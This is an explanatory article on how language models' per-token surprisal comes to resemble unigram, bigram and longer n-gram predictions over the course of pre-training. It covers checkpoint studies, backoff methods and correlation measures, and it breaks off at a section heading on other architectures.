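# How language model surprisal tracks n-gram statistics during pre-training

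## What are surprisal, n-gram models and training checkpoints?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this by training on a very large amount of text, and its predictions change in a regular order during training. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, had a model continue the words "This is" at several points in its training. After 100 updates it produced a row of commas. After 1,000 it repeated phrases such as "of the first", and by 10,000 it was writing ordinary sentences. The commas are roughly what a program would produce if it used only the frequency of each word and punctuation mark. "Of the first" is roughly what it would produce if it also used counts of which words follow which. Programs that predict text from such counts are called n-gram models, and they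 are decades older than today's language models. The probabilities that the newer models give to individual words also resemble n-gram predictions, following word frequency first, then counts of word pairs, then counts of longer and longer sequences.

### Tokens, steps and checkpoints

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which had 50,000 entries in the models of Chang and colleagues. Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. In *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) informally define a language model as just this collection of probabilities, one set for each possible context. A separate procedure generates text by picking a token according to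 the probabilities, adding it to the context and running the model again.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output. Pre-training, the main training stage, sets them by next-token prediction. In each training step, the model takes a batch of text and predicts the token at each position from the ones before it. The training program then calculates how changing each weight would affect the probabilities of the actual next tokens, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next.

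A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at a given training step. Researchers can load it and run the model as it was at that step on any text. A checkpoint study runs the same sentences through a series of checkpoints and compares the probabilities. Chang and colleagues saved 222 checkpoints in each of five training runs of a million steps. They spaced the checkpoints 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end.

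### Surprisal and the training loss

The usual measure of how well a model predicted a token is surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token given its context)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and a token with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and a token that the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0 bits. Surprisal depends only on the probability of the token that occurred, regardless of how the model divided the remaining probability among the other 49,999 tokens.

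The logarithm has a practical use. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each in its context, so the surprisals simply add up. Dividing the total by the number of tokens N gives the average:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log₂ P(token given its context) over all N tokens

This average is the training loss, the quantity that each step of pre-training tries to push down. Surprisal is thus nothing exotic. It is the loss on a single token, with the logarithm taken in base two. (Training software generally uses the natural logarithm instead, which makes every figure smaller by a factor of about 0.69.)

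A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens gives each one a probability of 1/50,000, so its surprisal is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, for every token in every context. Now suppose that it learns only how common each word is. In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) counted the words of the book itself and found that "the" makes up about 6% of the text and "polyphonic" about 0.00018%. If the model predicts from these frequencies alone, its surprisal is about 4.1 bits for each "the" and about 19.1 bits for each "polyphonic". This is worse for "polyphonic" than giving every token equal probability, but the average surprisal still falls a lot because "the" appears tens of thousands of times as often.

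Research on reading also uses the term surprisal. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, credits Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, with the theory that the difficulty of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. Several researchers who study checkpoints work in cognitive science, which is one reason they report surprisal for each token, while an engineer might look only at the average loss.

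### Predicting by counting

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the n−1 tokens before it and ignores everything earlier, and it gets its probabilities from counts:

P(token given the previous n−1 tokens) = (count of those n−1 tokens followed by the token) ÷ (count of those n−1 tokens)

A unigram model (n = 1) uses no context. Its probability for a token is the token's count divided by the number of tokens in the corpus, the text used for counting. A bigram model uses one previous token, a trigram model uses two, and so on up to the 5-gram model, which uses four.

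Here is a corpus small enough to count by hand. Capitals do not matter, and each full stop is a token:

- The cat sat quietly on the mat.
- The dog lay down on the mat.
- The bird sang loudly on the roof.
- The child sat down on the floor.

Each sentence has eight tokens, so there are 32 in all. Suppose that a new text contains "on the mat". The three simplest models give the word "mat" these probabilities:

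| Model | Context it uses | Count | Probability of "mat" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | none | 2 of 32 tokens are "mat" | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| Bigram | "the" | 2 of 8 cases of "the" lead to "mat" | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Trigram | "on the" | 2 of 4 cases of "on the" lead to "mat" | 1/2 | 1 bit |

More context also lowers average surprisal in real text. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment with unigram, bigram and trigram models built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. Converted to bits, the average surprisal per word was about 9.9 for the unigram model, 7.4 for the bigram model and 6.8 for the trigram model. The first word of context lowered the average by 2.5 bits and the second by only about 0.6.

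But as contexts get longer, they quickly become too rare to give reliable probabilities. In the new sentence "The dog sat quietly on the floor", a 4-gram model predicts the last word from "quietly on the", which occurs only once in the corpus, before "mat". It therefore gives "floor" a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal, even though the sentence is perfectly good. The trigram model uses only "on the", which is followed by "floor" in one case out of four, so the surprisal is 2 bits.

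A larger corpus reduces this problem but does not remove it. By the count Jurafsky and Martin use, Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 844 million word pairs, nearly a thousand times the number of words in the corpus, and about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ 5-grams. Most of these are gibberish, but any text that anyone could collect will lack many sensible ones. The common remedy is backoff, which uses a shorter context when the longer n-gram never occurs.

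The Russian mathematician A. A. Markov used this method in 1913 on the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, which he sorted by hand into vowels and consonants. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (Hayes, 2013) recounts that 43% of the letters were vowels. If each letter were independent of the one before, about 3,731 pairs of neighbouring letters should have been double vowels, but Markov found 1,104. The previous letter therefore carries information about the next one, and a table of pair counts captures that information.

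Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used such tables to generate text. The first sample consists of letters drawn at random. Later samples use the frequencies of single letters, then of letter pairs and triples, before starting again with whole words. The last sample, in which each word depends only on the one before, begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Each sample looks more like English than the previous one. Shannon built this progression from frequency to longer context by hand, but neural models go through something similar during training without being designed to.

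N-gram models came into practical use in the 1970s, when groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University built them into speech recognisers. A recogniser has to choose between similar-sounding phrases such as "back soonish" and "bassoon dish", and counts of word sequences are usually enough to make the choice.

Today's language models are neural networks, which do not store a table of counts. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) contrast n-gram models, which store how often sequences occurred, with neural models, which learn representations that let them generalise. A neural model that has seen many sentences about cats on mats may give a sensible probability to "a dog on a rug", even if it has never seen that exact phrase. An n-gram model can do so only to the extent that the same words have already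 occurred together. Neural models' resemblance to n-gram models is worth explaining because they are not explicitly trained to count.

### Pearson correlation

The usual measure of how closely a checkpoint resembles a bigram model is the Pearson correlation, written r. It compares two lists of equal length, such as the surprisals that the two models give to the same 100,000 tokens. To calculate it, we subtract each model's average surprisal from its surprisal on each token, then multiply the two differences for each token. We average these products over all tokens and divide by the product of the two lists' standard deviations, which gives a value between −1 and 1. The correlation is 1 if the lists rise together along a straight line, −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one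 list that a straight line through the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 81%.

The correlation r ignores a constant gap between two lists of surprisals because it compares each surprisal with the average of its own list. Suppose a checkpoint gives three tokens surprisals of 3, 6 and 12 bits, and a bigram model gives them 1, 4 and 10. The correlation is 1, even though the checkpoint gave each token a quarter of the probability that the bigram model did. A high correlation means that the same tokens have high or low surprisal under both models, with proportionate differences between tokens, but one model may still predict better than the other.

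### The models that researchers study

The checkpoint studies use three kinds of neural network. The transformer, which underlies nearly all well-known language models, can draw directly on every token in its context when it predicts the next one. A recurrent network reads the tokens one at a time and stores information about earlier ones in a memory of fixed size. A state-space model also has a fixed-size memory, but updates it with equations from the mathematics of physical systems, in a form that makes training on long texts fast. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a recurrent network with the RWKV design and a state-space model with the Mamba design.

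Most of the evidence comes from *Pythia*, a family of transformers that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released through the research group EleutherAI to study how models develop during training. The eight original sizes range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (another word for weights), and two smaller sizes, of 14 and 31 million, came later. Each training run used about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English documents. All the original sizes trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model at step 1,000 cannot come from the text they were trained on.

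Results from a single run might still depend on the random starting weights and the order of the text. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, therefore trained the five smallest sizes, up to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, with different starting weights and differently composed batches. This added about 7,000 checkpoints. Among the fifty runs, including the originals, they found only two outliers, both 410-million-parameter models with sudden jumps in the loss. The suite has no such repeats for models with 1 billion or more parameters, so its evidence about them comes from far fewer runs.

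Step numbers from different studies cannot be compared without accounting for batch size. Each Pythia step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps. Chang and colleagues used batches of 256 sequences of 128 tokens, or 32,768 tokens. After 1,000 steps, a Pythia model has therefore trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, 64 times as many as the 33 million for one of their models.

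Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step to the end. That is plenty for most of training but rather few for the beginning, when predictions change fastest. Only eleven checkpoints come before step 1,000, and none fall between steps 512 and 1,000, while the model trains on its second billion tokens. If the model most resembles some n-gram model in that gap, the saved checkpoints can only place the peak at step 512 or step 1,000.

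## How is surprisal compared with n-gram predictions at each checkpoint?

A checkpoint study computes the surprisal of the same tokens under each n-gram model and each checkpoint, then correlates the resulting lists. Chang and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues both use this method, but some details differ in ways that affect how comparable their figures are.

### Choosing unseen text

The test text should not occur in the training corpus. A neural model may have memorised passages it trained on, and the problem is worse for n-gram models. If "The dog sat quietly on the floor" were in the corpus, every 5-gram in it would have a count of at least one. Since most four-word contexts are rare, the 5-gram model would often give the correct word a probability close to 1 just because the test sentence was in the corpus. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) guarded against this in *Infini-gram* by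 deleting a document from their corpus if at least 80% of its 13-token sequences also occurred in the test text.

Chang and colleagues trained on 80% of their corpus and took the test text from the remaining 20%. They drew 100,000 sequences and picked ten tokens from each, for a total of one million tokens in context.

Michaelov and colleagues studied some models that were trained on the Pile and others that were trained on OpenWebText, another collection of web pages. They started with 250,000 sentences from a third corpus, FineWeb, that occurred in neither of the other two. From each sentence they kept, they picked one word at random, always the fifth or later so that a 5-gram model would have four words of context. The word also had to be a single token for every model. This left 77,999 words for the correlations. The sentences had no capital letters after the first word, so the set has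 almost no names. It probably also has few rare words, since tokenisers tend to split those into pieces. The results therefore describe fairly common lower-case words.

### Counting n-grams in the training corpus

Both groups counted n-grams in the model's whole training corpus, so the n-gram models stay fixed while the checkpoints change. At step 1,000, a Pythia model has trained on 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of its full run, but the comparison uses counts from all of the Pile. This hardly matters for the frequency of "the", because that many tokens are enough to estimate it. A rare 5-gram, however, may not have appeared in training yet.

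Counting on this scale used to be impractical. The obvious method is to store a table of every n-gram and its count, but Liu and colleagues calculate that the 5-gram table alone would take up 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Their program, infini-gram, stores no counts. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. In the four-sentence corpus about cats and mats, four positions begin with "on the", and sorting puts them next to one another:

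- on the floor
- on the mat
- on the mat
- on the roof

To count "on the mat", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with those words. The count is the number of entries from the first to the last, inclusive. The program finds each end by binary search, which halves the remaining list at every comparison, so each search needs only about 39 comparisons even for the 380 billion tokens of the Pile. The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for its place in the sorted list. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the n-gram is.

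Scoring a word with all five n-gram models requires at most nine counts: five for the sequences that end in the word and four for the contexts before it. Scoring 77,999 words therefore requires about 700,000 counts, which would take about four hours at 20 milliseconds each.

### Scoring tokens when the n-gram never occurs

Even the Pile lacks many sensible 5-grams, so the n-gram models need backoff. Liu and colleagues point out that if a model simply switches to a shorter context whenever a count is zero, the context length depends on which token it is scoring, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens no longer add up to 1.

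Chang and colleagues cite a method from Katz (1987), which solves this by discounting. Write h for the context and h′ for the same context without its earliest token. In outline, the method is:

P(token given h) = a slightly reduced probability, if the token ever follows h

P(token given h) = α(h) × P(token given h′), if it never does

The reductions free up some probability for tokens that never followed h, and α(h) is the number that makes the total 1. In the small corpus, for instance, "quietly on the" occurs once, before "mat". Suppose we reduce the probability of "mat" from 1 to 0.6 and divide the remaining 0.4 among the other tokens according to the trigram model, which we leave undiscounted for simplicity. After "on the", the trigram model gives "floor" and "roof" 1/4 each, so both get 0.2, and the total is 1 again.

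Michaelov and colleagues used a cruder rule from Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, who named it Stupid Backoff. It has no discounts, and the multiplier is always the same:

S(token given h) = count(h followed by the token) ÷ count(h), if that sequence occurs

S(token given h) = 0.4 × S(token given h′), if it does not

The rule repeats until it finds a sequence that occurs or runs out of context. With no context left, the score is the unigram probability. Michaelov and colleagues treat a count of zero as one at this last stage, so no word gets an infinite surprisal. (Their paper prints the second line with h in place of h′. That must be a misprint, since a rule that never shortened the context would never finish.)

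After "quietly on the", "floor" and "roof" now each score 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1, while "mat" keeps its score of 1. The words "cat", "dog", "bird" and "child", which follow "the" elsewhere, score 0.02 each, and all the remaining tokens together score 0.048. The scores add up to 1.328, so they are not probabilities, and their negative logarithms are surprisals only in a loose sense.

The rule is appealing because it takes little computation. Brants and colleagues built models from up to 2 trillion tokens, with up to 300 billion n-grams. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in a patent application with the same title, list as an advantage that the backoff score comes directly from relative frequencies, without calculating normalised probabilities. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the scores also perform about as well as properly smoothed n-gram models when the corpus is large.

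The wrong total has a limited effect on a correlation, because the calculation uses only the score of the token that occurred. The penalty for backing off has a larger effect. Each step multiplies the score by 0.4, which adds 1.32 bits, so a word that the 5-gram model scores by frequency alone gets 5.3 extra bits, while a word whose 5-gram occurs gets none. With Katz's method, the penalty varies with the context. The 5-gram correlations in the two studies are therefore not strictly comparable, although this should have little effect on when they rise and fall.

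### Scoring the checkpoints and correlating

The researchers then load each checkpoint, give it the text before each test token and record the token's surprisal. The neural model gets all the available context, up to 127 tokens in Chang and colleagues' sequences, while the 5-gram model gets only the previous four tokens. Michaelov and colleagues did this for 1,418 saved models, including 20 checkpoints from each Pythia run. They report log-probabilities, which are surprisals with the sign reversed. Reversing the sign for both the neural and n-gram models doesn't change the correlation between them.

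Here is an invented example with five tokens. The entries are surprisals in bits.

| Token | Unigram model | Bigram model | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| E | 12 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 5 | 8.4 | 5.6 |

To correlate the early checkpoint with the unigram model, we first subtract each column's average. This gives −3.4, −2.4, 0.6, 1.6 and 3.6 for the checkpoint and −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for the unigram model. Multiplying the two differences for each token and adding up the products gives 36. The squared differences add up to 33.2 for the checkpoint and 40 for the unigram model, so

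r = 36 ÷ √(33.2 × 40) = 0.99

(Using sums in place of averages makes no difference, since the number of tokens cancels out.) The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| | Correlation with unigram model | Correlation with bigram model |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.39 | 1.00 |

Tokens C and E account for most of the change. Both are fairly rare overall but likely after the token that precedes them, as "Francisco" is after "San". Their surprisals are 9 and 12 bits at the early checkpoint, in line with their frequency, and 4 and 5 bits at the later one.

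In a real study, researchers run this calculation on tens of thousands of tokens or more, for every checkpoint and all five n-gram models. They then plot the n-gram correlation for each order as a curve against the logarithm of the training step. On a logarithmic axis, steps 100 to 1,000 take up as much space as steps 10,000 to 100,000, which makes the early part of training easier to see. The highest point on each curve is the peak for that order, and the stretch of training around it is the n-gram phase.

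With 77,999 words, sampling error is small. The usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.0007 for a correlation of 0.9. This doesn't include differences between training runs, so Michaelov and colleagues average the curves over runs with different random seeds, where available, and plot 95% confidence intervals.

### Other measures of resemblance

Pearson correlation assumes a straight-line relation. Spearman correlation avoids this assumption by correlating the ranks of the surprisals instead of their values. In the example above, the early checkpoint ranks the five tokens in the same order as the unigram model, so their Spearman correlation is 1. A few extremely surprising tokens can dominate a Pearson correlation but have much less influence on a Spearman correlation. But ranks discard the sizes of the differences. The early checkpoint's Spearman correlation with the bigram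 model is 0.5, although it gives token E 8 bits more surprisal than the bigram model does. Michaelov and colleagues report both measures.

Neither correlation depends on the scale of the surprisals. A checkpoint that has barely begun to learn might give the five tokens 15.4, 15.5, 15.6, 15.7 and 15.8 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a model that treated every token as equally likely would give each one about 15.6 bits. Yet both of the checkpoint's correlations with the unigram model are exactly 1. A high correlation early in training can therefore come from a very slight tendency toward the n-gram model's predictions.

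Kullback-Leibler divergence would expose this case. It compares the full set of probabilities that two models give to the next token:

D(P, Q) = the sum, over every token in the vocabulary, of P(token) × log₂ [P(token) ÷ Q(token)]

Here P could be the n-gram model and Q the checkpoint. The divergence is 0 if both give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more. If the unigram model's average surprisal is 10 bits on text that follows its frequencies, its divergence from a model that gives every token equal probability is about 5.6 bits.

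The divergence also covers tokens that did not occur in the text. After "on the", the trigram model from the small corpus gives "mat" 1/2, "floor" 1/4 and "roof" 1/4. Suppose a checkpoint gives "mat" 1/2, "floor" 1/4, "roof" 1/8 and "dog" 1/8. If the next word is "mat", its surprisal is 1 bit under both models, but the divergence is 0.25 bits because the checkpoint gives "roof" half the probability that the trigram model does. The order of the two models also matters. With the checkpoint as P, the divergence is infinite because the trigram model gives "dog" a probability of zero.

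*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) calculates the divergence between n-gram models and Pythia checkpoints. Divergence requires normalized probabilities over the same vocabulary, so word-level Stupid Backoff scores cannot be used. A checkpoint with the right pattern of predictions but too little confidence can also have the same divergence as one with the wrong pattern, whereas a correlation distinguishes them.

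Belrose and colleagues also tested the checkpoints on artificial text, measuring each checkpoint's loss on 2,049-token sequences generated by n-gram models. Text from a bigram model has no grammar or topic beyond what word pairs produce. The lowest average loss any model could achieve on the generated text is the n-gram model's entropy, which is its average surprisal on its own text. The entropy was 2.89 bits per byte for unigram text and 2.04 for bigram text. Any loss above that minimum is the divergence between the n-gram model and the checkpoint, averaged over the generated contexts.

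The advantage of generated text over natural text is that it largely removes cues from grammar and topic. In ordinary English, a word that often follows the previous word usually fits the grammar and topic as well, so a checkpoint may resemble a bigram model while responding to those cues. But generated text is also unlike anything the model trained on, and the model may have low loss on it either because it learned the n-gram statistics in training or because it picks them up from the sequence in front of it. Belrose and colleagues suggest that this second process, in-context learning, is why loss on unigram and bigram text falls again later in training after rising.

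### Limits of the n-gram correlation

The predictions of different n-gram models are correlated, which makes the height of a single curve hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.632 between 5-gram log-probability and log token frequency, so a checkpoint that matched the 5-gram model perfectly would still have a correlation of 0.632 with the unigram model, even if frequency had no separate influence on its predictions. Neighbouring orders should overlap even more, because a 5-gram model that backs off gives the 4-gram model's score multiplied by 0.4. The timing of the peaks, and whether one curve falls while another rises, are better evidence. Researchers can also subtract the part of the 5-gram log-probability that frequency predicts, as Chang and colleagues did in a separate analysis, or put several predictors into one regression.

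"5-gram" also means slightly different things in the two studies. Chang and colleagues counted tokens, while Michaelov and colleagues counted words because their models split text into tokens differently. In "sat quietly on the mat", a word-level 5-gram model predicts "mat" from "sat quietly on the". If the tokeniser splits "quietly" in two, a token-level 5-gram model uses only "quietly on the". Michaelov and colleagues also divided word counts by the total number of tokens, which makes their unigram probabilities too low. This is harmless for the unigram curve because it adds the same number of bits to every word. But it can slightly distort the longer n-gram models, where only words that back off all the way to unigram frequency receive the extra bits.

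Finally, the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely a peak can be dated in each study. Chang and colleagues' checkpoints are only about 125 steps apart around step 1,000. The Pythia checkpoints that Michaelov and colleagues used roughly double in step number for most of training. If a correlation in the Pythia models is highest at step 4,000, the true peak could be anywhere between steps 2,000 and 8,000, or between about 4 and 17 billion tokens of training. If the correlations for two n-gram orders are highest at the same checkpoint, we can't tell from the peaks alone which came first.

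## In what order does surprisal come to match unigrams, bigrams and longer n-grams?

A model's surprisals match token frequency first, then bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram predictions in turn. Researchers worked out this order over about eight years, starting with networks that predicted text one character at a time.

### Early evidence from characters

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks designed to retain information for longer than simpler ones can. They used Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million characters) as training text. For comparison, they also trained small neural networks that could use only the previous one, two, three or four characters.

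These small networks stood in for n-gram models, which they approximated very closely with short contexts but rather roughly with four characters. On *War and Peace*, the network with one character of context had an average loss of 2.399, the same as a model built from counts. With two characters, the network's loss was 1.931 and the count model's was 1.928. With four, they were 1.451 and 1.314.

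The researchers then compared the LSTM's predictions with those of each small network during the first three passes through the training text, using a symmetric form of Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the first few iterations, the LSTM behaved like the one-character network. It then most resembled the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn.

A model that uses one previous character is a bigram model by the usual count, so this sequence ran from bigrams to 5-grams. Karpathy and colleagues did not test plain character frequency, so they could not have found a unigram phase. Four characters often fall within a single word, so the result had more to do with spelling than with word order. Karpathy and colleagues thought the result might still explain why Ilya Sutskever and colleagues, in a 2014 paper, found that their system translated better when it read the source sentence backwards.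 Reversal puts the start of the source sentence right before the start of the translation, which gives the network some short dependencies to learn first.

### Unigrams, then bigrams

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, extended the comparison to whole words and added frequency. They mainly compared how language models and children learn words. They trained four models of 37 to 109 million parameters for a million steps each on books and Wikipedia articles, and tested each model at 208 checkpoints. Two models, an LSTM and a GPT-2-style transformer, predicted each token from the ones before it. The other two, a bidirectional LSTM and the transformer BERT, predicted a hidden token from the text on both sides.

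"Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models" tracked the average surprisal of 611 words from a checklist that parents use to report their children's vocabulary. Every curve began near 14.9 bits, the surprisal of a random guess among the models' 30,000 tokens. Many curves then moved toward the surprisal that the word's frequency alone would give, even when this was worse than guessing. In the LSTM, the surprisal of "lollipop" rose before it fell. A model that was learning frequencies would show this rise, because "lollipop" makes up less than one in 30,000 tokens, but a model that was simply getting better at every word would not.

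Frequency also largely determined how soon a model learned a word. Chang and Bergen counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from its level under random guessing to its lowest value. Frequency accounted for 91 to 94% of the variation in when the models learned different words, and for about 1% in children. The models' first words included "and", "the" and "with", while "giraffe" and "popsicle" were among their last. Children's first words included "ball", "mommy" and "woof".

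The researchers tested directly for a unigram phase by calculating the divergence between each model's predictions and the token frequencies, using 16,000 sequences of unseen text. All four models' predictions approached the unigram distribution early in training and then moved away from it. The effect was strongest in the two LSTMs.

Learning unigram frequencies also brings a model closer to bigram predictions, so a fall in bigram divergence doesn't by itself show that the model has learned bigrams. For the models that predict the next token, the average divergence between the unigram and bigram distributions was 3.86 bits. A model that had perfectly learned only the frequencies would therefore be 3.86 bits from the bigram distribution, which is closer than an untrained model. The first fall in bigram divergence was mostly due to this effect. The better evidence of bigram learning is that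 the models kept approaching the bigram distribution as they moved away from the unigram distribution. They then reached a minimum bigram divergence and moved away from the bigram distribution as well.

This was less expected in the transformers than in the LSTMs. An LSTM reads tokens in sequence, so a strong influence from the latest token is to be expected. But these transformers started training with random position embeddings, so nothing in their design favoured the neighbouring token.

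### Peaks up to 5-grams

Chang and colleagues, who included both of these researchers, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained a 124-million-parameter transformer with the GPT-2 design five times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of text. Each run went more than six times through 5.1 billion tokens from the English part of OSCAR, a collection of web pages.

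The correlation with unigram surprisal peaked around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens, or about 0.1% of the run. The bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram peaks followed in that order. The paper marks these later peaks on a graph but doesn't give their steps. Michaelov and colleagues later found the same order in other architectures and in much larger models.

The order probably matters more than the timing. Chang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, over the first 10,000 steps, a common precaution known as warm-up. If the rate rose steadily, as it usually does, it had reached a tenth of its maximum by step 1,000. A quicker warm-up might well have produced an earlier peak.

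### What the models wrote at each stage

Chang and colleagues also had the checkpoints continue 100 passages of unseen text. Their paper illustrates the changes with continuations of "This is", shortened here:

| Step | Tokens of training | Continuation of "This is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "469 gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta" |
| 100 | 3.3 million | a row of commas, then "the the the the", then more commas |
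| 1,000 | 33 million | "a few of the first of the same of the world's" |
| 10,000 | 330 million | "a great way to make a difference in your life" |
| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | "a very important part of the process" |
| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | "a great opportunity to own a beautiful home" |

At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. Most of the rest were words like "to", "of" and "and". By step 1,000 the models were producing short phrases, especially "of the first", which appeared in 86.5% of continuations and at least twice in 71.1%. At step 10,000 the models generally wrote coherent sentences, although 10.8% of continuations still contained a three-word phrase at least three times. That figure fell to 6.0% at step 100,000 and 4.7% at the end of training, when the models could keep a text coherent over several sentences.

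The 99.8% figure makes the early models look more extreme than they were, because the researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.3, which favours the most probable tokens. Sampling at this temperature raises each probability to the power of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A word half as probable as "the" then appears only a tenth as often. Even a true unigram model would produce little besides its few most common tokens at this temperature, although most ordinary text consists of other words.

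### Agreement between training runs

To check whether their five runs resembled one another, Chang and colleagues correlated the surprisals of every pair of runs at each checkpoint. After step 1,000, the correlation was always above 0.95. It was highest almost exactly at the unigram peak, declined slowly to a low point near the 5-gram peak, and then rose for the rest of training.

High agreement at the unigram peak makes sense because there is only one set of token frequencies to learn, and 33 million tokens are enough to estimate the common ones well. Longer contexts leave more room for runs to differ. If "quietly on the" has rarely or never appeared in a run's training data, the model could predict the next word from "on the" alone, or from what followed "softly on the" and "silently on the". Both methods are sensible, but they give somewhat different probabilities. Chang and colleagues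 conclude from the dip that models vary at least somewhat in how they generalise beyond bigrams.

Some of the dip may come from the runs having seen different text. Each run trained on the collection in a different order, and a full pass took about 156,000 steps. By step 10,000, each run had therefore seen only about 6% of the text, mostly a different 6% from the other runs. The runs also had different starting weights, so the experiment cannot separate the two influences.

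Correlation also doesn't measure how confident each run is, and it is near 0 for two untrained models even though both give every token almost the same probability. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) therefore calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between repeated Pythia runs for five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

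The broad pattern survived. The runs hardly changed in similarity until about step 16, then quickly became more alike until step 256, as their predictions moved from equal probabilities to token frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they grew apart as they began to use context. After that the larger models slowly came together again, while runs of the smallest ones finished about as far apart as they had started. (Step 256 of a Pythia run comes after about 540 million tokens, 16 times as many as at Chang and colleagues' unigram peak, which is another reason not to take the date too seriously.)

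The average loss fell throughout, so each run was getting better at predicting text even while the runs were growing apart. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the runs differed most on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The runs agreed much better on frequent tokens and on function words, such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they agreed less at the end of training than before it began.

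In *How a model got its weights*, Trott suggests that the runs first converge because even small models can learn simple n-gram statistics, and then diverge because they generalise in subtly different ways. Larger models may converge again because they learn the same description of how language works. Trott calls this explanation speculative, and the claim about larger models is the hardest part to test.

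Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in agreement between repeated Pythia runs' answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. The runs' next-token probabilities were already diverging at the peak, so agreement about the best answer doesn't simply follow agreement about the next token.

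### What "overfit" and "peak" mean here

Chang and Bergen, like Chang and colleagues, write that models "overfit" to unigram and then bigram predictions. In machine learning, overfitting usually means doing well on training data and worse on new data. That is not the problem here, because the researchers measured the models' resemblance to n-gram predictions on unseen text. At the unigram peak, Chang and colleagues' models had also seen less than 1% of their training text, and only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise it.

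Here, "overfit" means that a model temporarily relies on a simple statistic more than it should. In a sentence about a child in a sweet shop, "lollipop" is much more likely than its overall frequency suggests, and a model in the unigram phase mostly misses this. The models' resemblance to a unigram model rose and then fell, and the fall is important evidence of overfitting. Any model that gets better at prediction will come to resemble a unigram model to some extent, because frequent words are more likely to come next, but that alone should make the resemblance rise and then level off. Since it fell, the models must for a while have been closer to the unigram distribution than good predictions are.

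A model most resembles a unigram model at the unigram peak, but it may still differ from one in obvious ways. At step 1,000, when the correlation with frequency was highest, the models were writing "of the first" over and over. A unigram model would produce that phrase only by chance, so the models were already using context to some extent, even though frequency was still the best simple description of their surprisals.

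Likewise, the 5-gram peak does not imply that the models used only four tokens of context. Chang and colleagues say only that the predictions "loosely match" different n-gram models. They warn that a model can give a token the same surprisal at two points in training for different reasons, relying on frequency at one and on something more sophisticated at the other. Each peak also summarizes a million tokens, and the surprisal of an individual token can rise or fall sharply at quite different times.

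## Does the same order appear in other architectures, corpora and model sizes?

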